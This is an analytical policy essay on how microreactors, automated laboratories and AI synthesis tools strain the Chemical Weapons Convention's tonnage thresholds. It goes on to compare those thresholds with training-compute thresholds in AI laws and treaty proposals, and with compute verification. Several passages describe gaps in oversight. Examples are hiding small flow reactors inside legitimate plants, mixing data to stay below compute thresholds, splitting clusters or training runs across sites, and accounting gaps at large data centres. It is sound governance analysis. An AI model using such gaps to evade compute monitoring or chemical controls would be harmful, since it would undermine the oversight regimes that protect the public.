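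A microreactor is a flow reactor with narrow channels, often less than a millimetre across. It loses heat quickly because all the liquid is close to a wall. A round channel half a millimetre wide has 2,000 times as much wall per litre of liquid as a round tank one metre wide. Chemists can therefore run fast, hot reactions that might get out of control in a tank, and an accident involves only a little material. This is a large part of why microreactors appeal to industry. A 2016 conference listed by SCI (2016), a British society for the chemical industry, included a talk called "Hazardous chemistry meets microreactors".

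A company can make more of a product by running a small continuous reactor for longer or adding identical units beside it, without redesigning the process for a bigger vessel. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) describes modules that chemists connect in series or in parallel so that one system can make several different medicines. The Board, a panel of independent experts, noted that automated modules had made DNA fragments and peptides for many years. Newer flow systems can carry out a much wider range of reactions.

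### A few grams a minute

A year has 525,600 minutes, so a device that continuously makes 1 gram a minute produces about 0.5 tonnes a year. At 4 grams a minute, roughly the weight of a teaspoon of sugar, it produces 2.1 tonnes. The table converts some of the treaty's yearly thresholds into grams per minute.

| Yearly threshold | What it triggers | Equivalent non-stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Declaration of a Schedule 2 precursor | 1.9 grams a minute |
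| 10 tonnes | Routine inspection for a Schedule 2 precursor | 19 grams a minute |
| 30 tonnes | Declaration of a Schedule 3 chemical or a single PSF chemical | 57 grams a minute |
| 200 tonnes | Routine inspection for Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals | 381 grams a minute |

A device that makes 4 grams a minute would pass the 1-tonne threshold within a year even if it stood idle for six months.

The treaty also counts output from small reactors, so a company that made 2 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor on a bench would have to declare the site. Five such reactors in one plant would make more than 10 tonnes and open the site to routine inspection. If they made an unlisted sulfur compound instead, it would take 15 to reach the 30-tonne declaration threshold.

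Small reactors therefore don't create a legal loophole for listed chemicals. But the OPCW depends on the company and its government to report the reactor, and others are less likely to notice an unreported reactor if it is small.

### What shrinks and what doesn't

Suppose a batch plant makes 2 tonnes of a chemical a year in 50 weekly batches of 40 kilograms. If the product is a fifth of the mixture, the vessel has to hold 200 kilograms. A flow reactor with the same yearly output processes about 20 grams of mixture a minute. If each portion takes five minutes to react, the reactor contains only 100 grams, 1/2,000 of what the batch vessel holds.

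A plant with so little material in process would release much less in a leak, so it needs a smaller room, less cooling and less ventilation. The plant is safer, but an inspector, a neighbour or an intelligence analyst has fewer signs by which to recognise a dangerous process. The rules for Schedule 1 facilities address this by banning continuous operation as well as limiting vessel size. Ordinary industry faces no such ban, and one would be hard to justify because flow production is often safer.

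However, the same amount of material still has to flow through the plant. In this example, about 10.5 tonnes of raw materials and solvents must arrive each year, and more than 8 tonnes must leave as waste or be reused. The deliveries amount to roughly one 200-kilogram drum a week, which would be unusual at a private house but would go unnoticed at a pesticide works that receives hundreds of drums. Small reactors therefore matter most inside plants that already have a legitimate reason to buy chemicals. Routine inspections are also least likely to find them there, because inspectors concentrate on the declared production lines.

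Tonnage thresholds still work about as well as they ever did for full-scale industrial flow plants, because these plants are easy to see and hard to convert. According to the OPCW report of 2018, they are typically large systems optimised to make one product.

### Two decades of warnings

*Trends in processing and manufacturing that will affect implementation*, a 2002 lecture at a chemists' workshop, described tiny computer-controlled reactors that could make significant quantities of toxic chemicals in a corner of a larger plant. It added that new catalysts and automatic controls would reduce emissions, leaving inspectors fewer clues about what a plant had made.

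Nguyen, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons research centre in California, brought the issue to a wider audience in the journal *Science* in August 2005. Nguyen's main concern, quoted in Energy Daily, was that such advances would make it "more difficult to monitor and verify compliance". According to the laboratory's press release, *Technological advances could reduce effectiveness of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2005), Nguyen wanted the OPCW to work with the technology's inventors and industry experts. The release also reports a call for countries to carry out UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires them to criminalise proliferation and control exports.

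Several studies followed before the treaty's 2008 review conference. The Arms Control Association's *Advances in Science and Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention* drew on them to argue that governments had to adapt how they applied the treaty. But it described the revolution in the life sciences, and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology, as the most significant development.

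In its report to the 2013 review conference, the Scientific Advisory Board advised that the Technical Secretariat would need to know more about new production technologies. The Board repeated this advice in 2018, writing that the use of microreactors to shrink the footprint of a system making chemical weapons "remains of concern", but adding that ordinary laboratory glassware is also small, easy to conceal and easy to take apart. It asked for a review of the thresholds because of potent drugs, toxins and biological production, and did not propose a threshold for flow reactors.

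By the next conference, the Board was paying more attention to how people might obtain the equipment. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) noted that 3D printers could produce chemical reactors and could now print in metal alloys and chemically resistant plastics. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), published 18 years after Nguyen's article, the Director-General acknowledged that industrial production had "evolved dramatically" since the negotiations, made monitoring production technologies a priority, and said their effect on verification merited in-depth examination.

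The Board had some reason for caution, because forecasts about the chemical industry have a poor record. In its 2018 report, it acknowledged that biological methods of making bulk chemicals had spread less than predicted at the previous conference, partly because oil was cheap. Forecasters also often miss changes that do occur. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017) found that nobody had recognised several major changes in the industry until they were already happening. A speaker from CEFIC, the European trade association, told the workshop that China now accounted for roughly 40% of world production, whereas in 1997 the three main producing regions were Europe, Japan and the United States.

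### How far industry has adopted flow reactors

By 2016 flow reactors had moved beyond research. The SCI conference that year included talks on their value for the commercial manufacture of fine and speciality chemicals, which are complex products made in modest amounts. The OPCW (2024) reported a session at which the Board heard a briefing called "From batch to flow".

Adoption has been slower in medicines, where small, versatile plants are common. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and companies are reluctant to add to that time by developing a new manufacturing system. Changing the process for an existing drug means validating it again for regulators. The Board therefore expected flow production to arrive mainly with new products, except where a change was needed for safety. If so, drugs whose makers chose a flow process in 2016 would still be coming onto the market,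 and factories would adopt flow production long after it was routine in laboratories.

None of this establishes how many plants could use small flow reactors to make a scheduled chemical. The treaty's declarations would not help, because they do not record whether a chemical was made in a flow reactor or a tank.

### Automated laboratories and artificial intelligence

Flow reactors are easy to automate, since a computer can adjust a pump or a heater while a sensor checks what comes out. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a temporary working group of the Board, describes software that proposes multi-step routes to a chosen molecule and suggests reaction conditions. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also decides which experiment to run next, and robots carry it out. Customers of a "cloud" laboratory design experiments over the internet, and the owner's machines carry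 them out. The report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratory services.

The working group explains that making a chemical weapon used to require precursors, special equipment, suppliers and skill that people acquire only through practice, especially in solving problems and increasing output. AI tools lower the skill barrier. The group also cites an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be very toxic, including some related to known agents.

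Tonnage thresholds apply only when somebody makes a chemical, so they cannot cover a list of molecules. Automation changes who makes the chemical. If a customer orders a synthesis from a cloud laboratory, the laboratory is the producer and would presumably have to make any declaration. But these laboratories mostly run many small experiments and would rarely approach even the 1-tonne threshold for Schedule 2 precursors.

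The group also points out that watching who buys chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture" when the customer handles neither. Another concern is that AI could identify routes to known agents that start from unlisted chemicals. A producer using such a route might avoid the Schedule 2 and 3 thresholds, however low they were. The group suggests that the OPCW use the same kind of software to look for these gaps.

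In March 2026 the group found that automated laboratories were still used mainly in advanced research. It expected them to spread as commercial systems became cheaper to run and needed less expertise.

### The case for scepticism

A small reactor's narrow channels can block when solids form in them, and the Board listed blockages and leaks as safety problems that anyone misusing the technology would also have to overcome. Researchers have shown that flow systems can handle some solids, but a demonstration in an expert laboratory doesn't establish that a system can produce reliably for months. Corrosive chemicals damage pumps, seals and channel walls, and thin walls have little material to lose. 3D printing doesn't remove this problem. In 2018 the Board warned that printed plastic can contaminate the chemicals and that printing metal parts may require expensive machines.

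The need for skilled people is another constraint. Someone has to develop the process, notice when it drifts and repair it safely. A group with that expertise could probably do a good deal of harm with conventional equipment. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin before this technology was widely available, and the Syrian air force dropped cylinders of chlorine.

The sceptics have a strong case about precursors. A microreactor cannot make 2 tonnes of product from less than 2 tonnes of material, so its operator still has to buy, store and move the chemicals. Export licences and suppliers alert to suspicious orders work just as well against a bench-top device as against a factory.

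The comparison with glassware is weaker. The Board made it for small amounts, where it holds, because making a few grams takes no more space in a flask than in a microreactor. Making a tonne in flasks would take a great many flasks and people to tend them, while a flow reactor can run through the night. Skill, the barrier sceptics rely on most after precursors, is also the one AI is most likely to lower.

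The risk from small flow reactors therefore looks low for both very small and very large quantities. A terrorist group that wants a few kilograms doesn't need one, and an army that wants thousands of tonnes cannot hide its supply of raw materials. The reactors would be most useful to a government that already controlled a chemical works and wanted between a few hundred kilograms and a few tonnes.

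### Lowering the tonnages

Lowering the thresholds is the simplest response, but it would do little to expose hidden production. A device that makes 4 grams a minute already exceeds the 1-tonne annual threshold for Schedule 2 precursors, and an operator who hides it would ignore a lower threshold too. A cut to 100 kilograms would require declarations from honest firms with smaller devices, such as one that makes half a tonne a year.

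Inspecting smaller producers would take a lot of inspectors' time. If the Schedule 2 inspection threshold were lowered to the declaration threshold, another 228 sites would become inspectable, according to the OPCW's figures for the end of 2024. An initial inspection of each site, at the average of 18 inspector-days, would take about 4,100 inspector-days in total, nearly twice what the OPCW used for all industry inspections in 2024.

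The case for lower thresholds is stronger for highly potent drugs. In 2018 the Board observed that the plants that make them can resemble Schedule 1 facilities and still fall below the declaration threshold. Its example was a class of cancer drugs made of a cell poison attached to an antibody. Their makers used reactors of up to 600 litres, but each batch weighed no more than 3 kilograms, so a plant would have to make at least 10,000 batches to reach 30 tonnes.

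To include a plant that made one such batch a week, the threshold would have to fall to about 150 kilograms, one two-hundredth of the present figure for PSF chemicals. Lowering it that far for every PSF chemical would add a great many harmless plants. The lower threshold could be limited to potent drugs, but governments would then have to define "potent", which would probably revive the dispute over toxicity lists that they abandoned in the 1980s.

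To make room for such plants, the Board suggested exempting some makers of unlisted chemicals whose products and processes pose little risk. If governments exempted a third of the 4,441 inspectable sites, the 137 inspections in 2024 would cover 4.6% of the remainder instead of 3.1%. The Board also asked whether anyone could accurately monitor Schedule 3 chemicals made in quantities above 100,000 tonnes a year. Exemptions would save money, but would-be violators would learn from each one where inspectors no longer go.

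### Counting equipment

Another approach is to track the reactors themselves. Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Convention, a Treaty for the Future?* proposes a register of customers who buy microreactors capable of making chemical weapons, because a facility that uses them is quick to set up and dismantle. The register would rely on honest sellers, as does the British rule that makes Schedule 3 producers name their customers. Officials could ask questions before the buyer had made anything.

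Anyone drawing up a list of reactors to regulate would first have to decide which ones to include. Volume would not work as a test, because a reactor that holds 100 grams can make 2 tonnes a year, and output depends on the reaction as well as the device. Negotiators had the same problem when they tried to define production capacity. A broad definition would cover university and drug-discovery laboratories, where flow reactors are increasingly common, while a narrow one would be easy to design around. Buyers could also print their own reactors or assemble them from general-purpose parts.

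An international register would probably require a formal amendment to the treaty, since it would create a new kind of declaration. Individual governments could act sooner through export licensing, as Nguyen recommended, though these licences do not cover domestic sales.

### Choosing sites better

A cheaper option would be to improve how the Secretariat chooses among the sites it can already inspect. The Board recommended reassessing which product groups are most relevant to the treaty, so that plants in those groups would be more likely to be inspected. If the Secretariat also began using reports from earlier inspections, it could take account of any flow equipment inspectors had seen.

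But the score ranks only sites that are already open to inspection, so it could never lead inspectors to a small drug plant below the thresholds. It would also depend on inspectors noticing unusual processes. The 2017 workshop stressed that this requires current knowledge of production methods, and training takes time away from inspections.

The Board also proposed that OPCW staff visit National Authorities to review how they collect data from companies. This might uncover plants missing from the declarations. The Board thought that greater confidence in the declarations could eventually allow fewer inspections, though in the meantime the OPCW would have to pay for both the visits and the inspections.

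The working group recommended watching for digital signs that AI and remote laboratories are being misused, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis-planning services or attempts by users to hide their identity. It also wanted the Secretariat to list the companies that offer these tools, especially those that do not check their users, and encourage them to adopt safeguards. Commercial services can keep logs and verify customers, but open-source programs run on users' own computers leave no record with a provider. The OPCW also has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

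All these proposals need staff who understand the technology. Speaking for Germany at the Executive Council on 11 March 2026, Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski welcomed the working group's 16 recommendations and the creation of a post for an AI adviser (Korczynski, 2026).

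## Chemical thresholds as a precedent for AI compute thresholds

Writers on AI policy treat the Convention as a precedent for thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws and treaty proposals use training compute much as the Convention uses tonnes. A developer that exceeds the limit must report the model, accept extra duties or, under some proposals, stop.

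### What AI proposals take from the Convention

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from the Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. It cites the OPCW as a precedent for inspecting AI chip factories and for short-notice data centre visits modelled on challenge inspections.

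*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the OPCW with four other arms-control arrangements and draws lessons about voting power, incentives to join and enforcement. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), published on the website Lawfare, applies these case studies to proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Wasil warns that the OPCW and IAEA both depend on governments for enforcement. For example, the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia supported Syria and blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council.

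*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 essay from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, and bilateral treaties 5%. The essay therefore proposes a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially on how the OPCW involves industry. The inspectorate would continuously monitor such things as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

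Nearly all of this work is about the OPCW as an institution. The two papers of 2024, the Lawfare article and the Uppsala essay do not discuss any tonnages. The paper on verification methods mentions the three Schedules in one sentence, as an example of matching inspections to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also mentions the Schedules without quantities, and reports that another group of researchers sees precursor control as a strong analogy for compute control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, draws on the history of nuclear and biological weapons and does not mention the Convention.

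*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with several compute thresholds. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for challenge inspections, the declaration of weapons factories and domestic legislation, but its precedents for numerical limits are the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests, the warship limits of 1922 and the START limits on nuclear arsenals.

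Those precedents are all ceilings, which suits a treaty that would ban large training runs. Most of the Convention's industrial thresholds only trigger declarations and inspections, so they are a closer precedent for the AI laws that governments have already passed.

### The thresholds in AI laws and proposals

| Rule | Status | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 operations | Risk assessment, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents |
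| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework as well |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
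| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Computing power of more than 16 H100 chips | Registration and monitoring |

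The proposed ban begins at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties and a hundredth of California's threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than existing legislation.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the New York revenue test. The Convention has no such test, so a small firm that uses 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol has the same duties as a large one. A revenue test spares start-ups and universities, but it measures a developer's sales, which may have little to do with its model's capabilities. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a safety framework. The chemical rules have a similar weakness for small plants that make potent drugs.

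Scher and colleagues give reasons for their figures but call them guesses. They set the ban slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. They wanted the reporting threshold to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The chip limit is based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

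### Separate tiers and riskier categories

The Convention's separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, usually a factor of ten apart, give the OPCW early notice of a growing plant. An AI version would require developers to report training runs above one threshold and admit inspectors above a higher one. According to Ansari, the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. A developer whose training runs grew at that pace would take about 20 months to go from the first threshold to one ten times higher.

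None of the laws and proposals in the table has this arrangement. In the MIRI draft, every run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so reporting and inspection begin at the same point. The draft also bans runs above 10^24. These rules are closer to those for Schedule 1, under which every declared facility is open to inspection and no country may hold more than a tonne of these chemicals.

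The EU has no separate compute threshold for inspection either, although The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that would give some early notice. Cloud companies would track each customer's chip time and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold.

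AI policy has already included lower thresholds for riskier categories. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required reports on most models trained with more than 10^26 operations but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. These thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with 300 for the declaration thresholds for phosgene and PFIB.

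Because of the word "primarily", a developer could move from the lower threshold to the higher one by mixing biological sequences with enough other data. Similarly, a plant can avoid declaring thiodiglycol by keeping it in a solution of 30% or less.

AI models are also harder to sort by risk than chemicals are. A chemist knows which compound a reaction is meant to produce, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model can do before training it. They therefore set the same thresholds for all models and let the treaty's technical body make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

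Existing treaties do not consistently match scrutiny to risk either. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that treaties on high-risk subjects scored about 14 points higher on its index of verification than those on low-risk subjects. But there were many exceptions, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored low.

### A catch-all based on capacity

For plants that make no listed chemical, the Convention's negotiators based the thresholds on tonnage rather than capacity, partly because a vessel's capacity depends on the chemical and the process. This is much less of a problem for AI, because a chip can perform roughly the same number of operations per second whichever model it is training. Governments can therefore register computing capacity without knowing what its owner plans to do with it.

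Executive Order 14110 used this approach for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The MIRI limit of 16 H100s is more than 6,000 times lower. Under that limit, chips are counted together if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on the same task, and owners may not split up a cluster to avoid registration. By contrast, the Convention's Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each plant separately, even when several share a site.

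The MIRI draft limits both the equipment and the total amount of work, just as the Convention limits both vessel size and yearly production at a country's main Schedule 1 facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but would need much longer to break the ban.

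The EU's AI Act has another kind of catch-all, which lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The OPCW has no such power, so its Secretariat cannot add a plant below every tonnage threshold to the list, even if the plant's equipment looks suitable for making nerve agent.

### Selecting sites and settling the numbers

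Each year the OPCW can visit only about 3% of the inspectable plants that make unlisted chemicals, so it chooses them by a weighted random draw. An AI inspectorate with too few inspectors could use a similar draw, weighted toward larger clusters or those with faster connections. None of the AI proposals described here includes one. The MIRI draft requires continuous monitoring at every registered cluster and lets the technical body order governments to move chips into fewer buildings if there are too many sites to monitor.

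That would be a much more demanding system than the OPCW's, and it might not survive a budget crisis. If governments had to select sites by draw instead, they would also have to decide how much geography should count. The OPCW's formula gives more weight to countries with few sites. Under a similar formula for AI, inspectors could end up visiting many small clusters and visiting the largest data centres less often.

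The MIRI draft includes challenge inspections modelled on the Convention's but reverses the voting rule. The OPCW's Executive Council needs a three-quarters majority to stop a challenge inspection. Under the draft, a council that initially consists of the United States and China must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Uppsala essay proposes automatic inspections when monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no government would have to accuse another.

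The exact figures in an AI treaty would probably come from bargaining, as they did for the Convention. Daley gives an example from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the tests that would have required these inspections.

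All the thresholds for training compute in the table are powers of ten, as were many of the bids for chemical thresholds. They look as if they were chosen by order of magnitude rather than calculated. But AI negotiators would have better data than the chemical negotiators, who had to ask governments how many plants exceeded each trial figure. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

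Negotiators would also have to agree on how to count operations. Chips can perform operations at different levels of precision, and less precise operations are quicker. The MIRI draft counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher, which brings more training runs above the threshold. The American rule for chemical mixtures instead uses the percentage by weight or by volume, whichever is lower, which exempts more mixtures.

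### Falling compute requirements

The strongest objection to the analogy is that the effect of a given amount of compute changes over time. A tonne of thiodiglycol can make at most 1.3 tonnes of mustard agent, just as it could when the United States proposed its threshold in 1988. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the amount of thiodiglycol needed to make mustard agent fell that fast, the 1-tonne threshold would have to drop to about 17 grams after ten years to cover the same amount of agent.

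Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same estimate.

A rule limited to training also misses the computing done when people use a model. Daley notes that reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, can gain new abilities without another training run. Schedule 3 thresholds have a similar gap, since they apply to companies that produce phosphorus trichloride but not to those that buy and use it.

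The Uppsala essay also argues that the Convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The contrast is fair for the weapons but less so for the ways people could make them. Small continuous reactors have already weakened the link between how much a plant produces and how easy the plant is to notice.

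The essay also contrasts sarin, which has no civilian use, with computer chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But phosgene, which has civilian uses, would be a better comparison. The OPCW has inspected plants with legitimate products for decades and has difficulty judging what else they could make. AI inspectors would face a similar problem.

### Copies and large data centres

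A government that wants another tonne of nerve agent has to make it, which requires more precursors and gives inspectors another chance to notice, whereas a developer has to train a model only once and can then copy it. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not recall models already released to the public, so their draft has a separate limit on further training of existing models.

Occasional inspections are much less useful for AI because models can be copied. A late inspection of a chemical plant may still lead to the destruction of a stockpile, but if inspectors discover a training run only after someone has copied the model, Daley writes, the inspection system "provides information, not a warning". If inspectors visited 3% of data centres a year at random, they would have less than a 1% chance of arriving at a particular one during a three-month training run.

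Very large data centres would also create an accounting problem like the one at phosgene plants. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed performs about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year. A 1% gap in its records would be 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide a training run above the EU threshold. According to Ansari, the EU and the United States relied on developers to report their own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

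More detailed records would narrow the gap but reveal more about a company's work. Daley expects this to be a central problem for an AI treaty, because monitoring good enough to reassure one country could also help it to spy on another. Daley proposes designing the monitoring to reveal whether a developer is complying and as little else as possible. The Convention does this crudely by letting plants report output as a range. An AI developer could similarly report that a run used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, although inspectors would then have a less precise figure to compare with the records.

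### The advantage of a narrow supply chain

Chips are easier to control than chemicals in one important respect, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from a small number of factories, whereas the OPCW has more than 5,000 declared sites to cover, and many other sites could make relevant chemicals.

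The largest clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. This advantage could disappear if training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would need fewer than 100 in a little over four years, assuming the same chips and training time.

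Developers may also be able to spread a training run across several sites. Ansari cites research showing that large-scale training can work with connections a hundred times slower than before. China is building its own chip industry. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip production could stop being useful for oversight between about 2032 and 2036, while the most ambitious monitoring hardware would take at least six to eight years to develop and install widely.

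### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call compute a pragmatic proxy that governments can measure and use before a dangerous model exists. They argue that tests of a model's abilities cannot replace it because they may miss unknown dangers. The case for tonnage is similar because companies already measure it and negotiators found the alternatives harder to apply.

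Two proposals would revise the compute threshold regularly, as models come to need less compute for the same performance. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Miotti and Wasil would have countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The European Commission can already change the EU threshold without full parliamentary approval, though Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so.

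The Convention is a discouraging precedent for keeping AI compute thresholds up to date. Its production thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 have not changed since 1993, and the addition of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 took effect almost 20 months after it was proposed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would fall about sixfold in that time.

To avoid such delays, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. This ban would slow the decline in compute requirements and so reduce the need for revisions, but inspectors would have to monitor researchers and their ideas as well as chips.

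Governments would also have to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. That makes sense if the aim is to cover only the largest models, since developers use more compute every year, but the threshold has to fall if the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. At the rates given above, a threshold of 10^25 would rise to about 6 × 10^26 in three years if it followed the largest models, or fall to about 4 × 10^23 if it followed a fixed level of ability.
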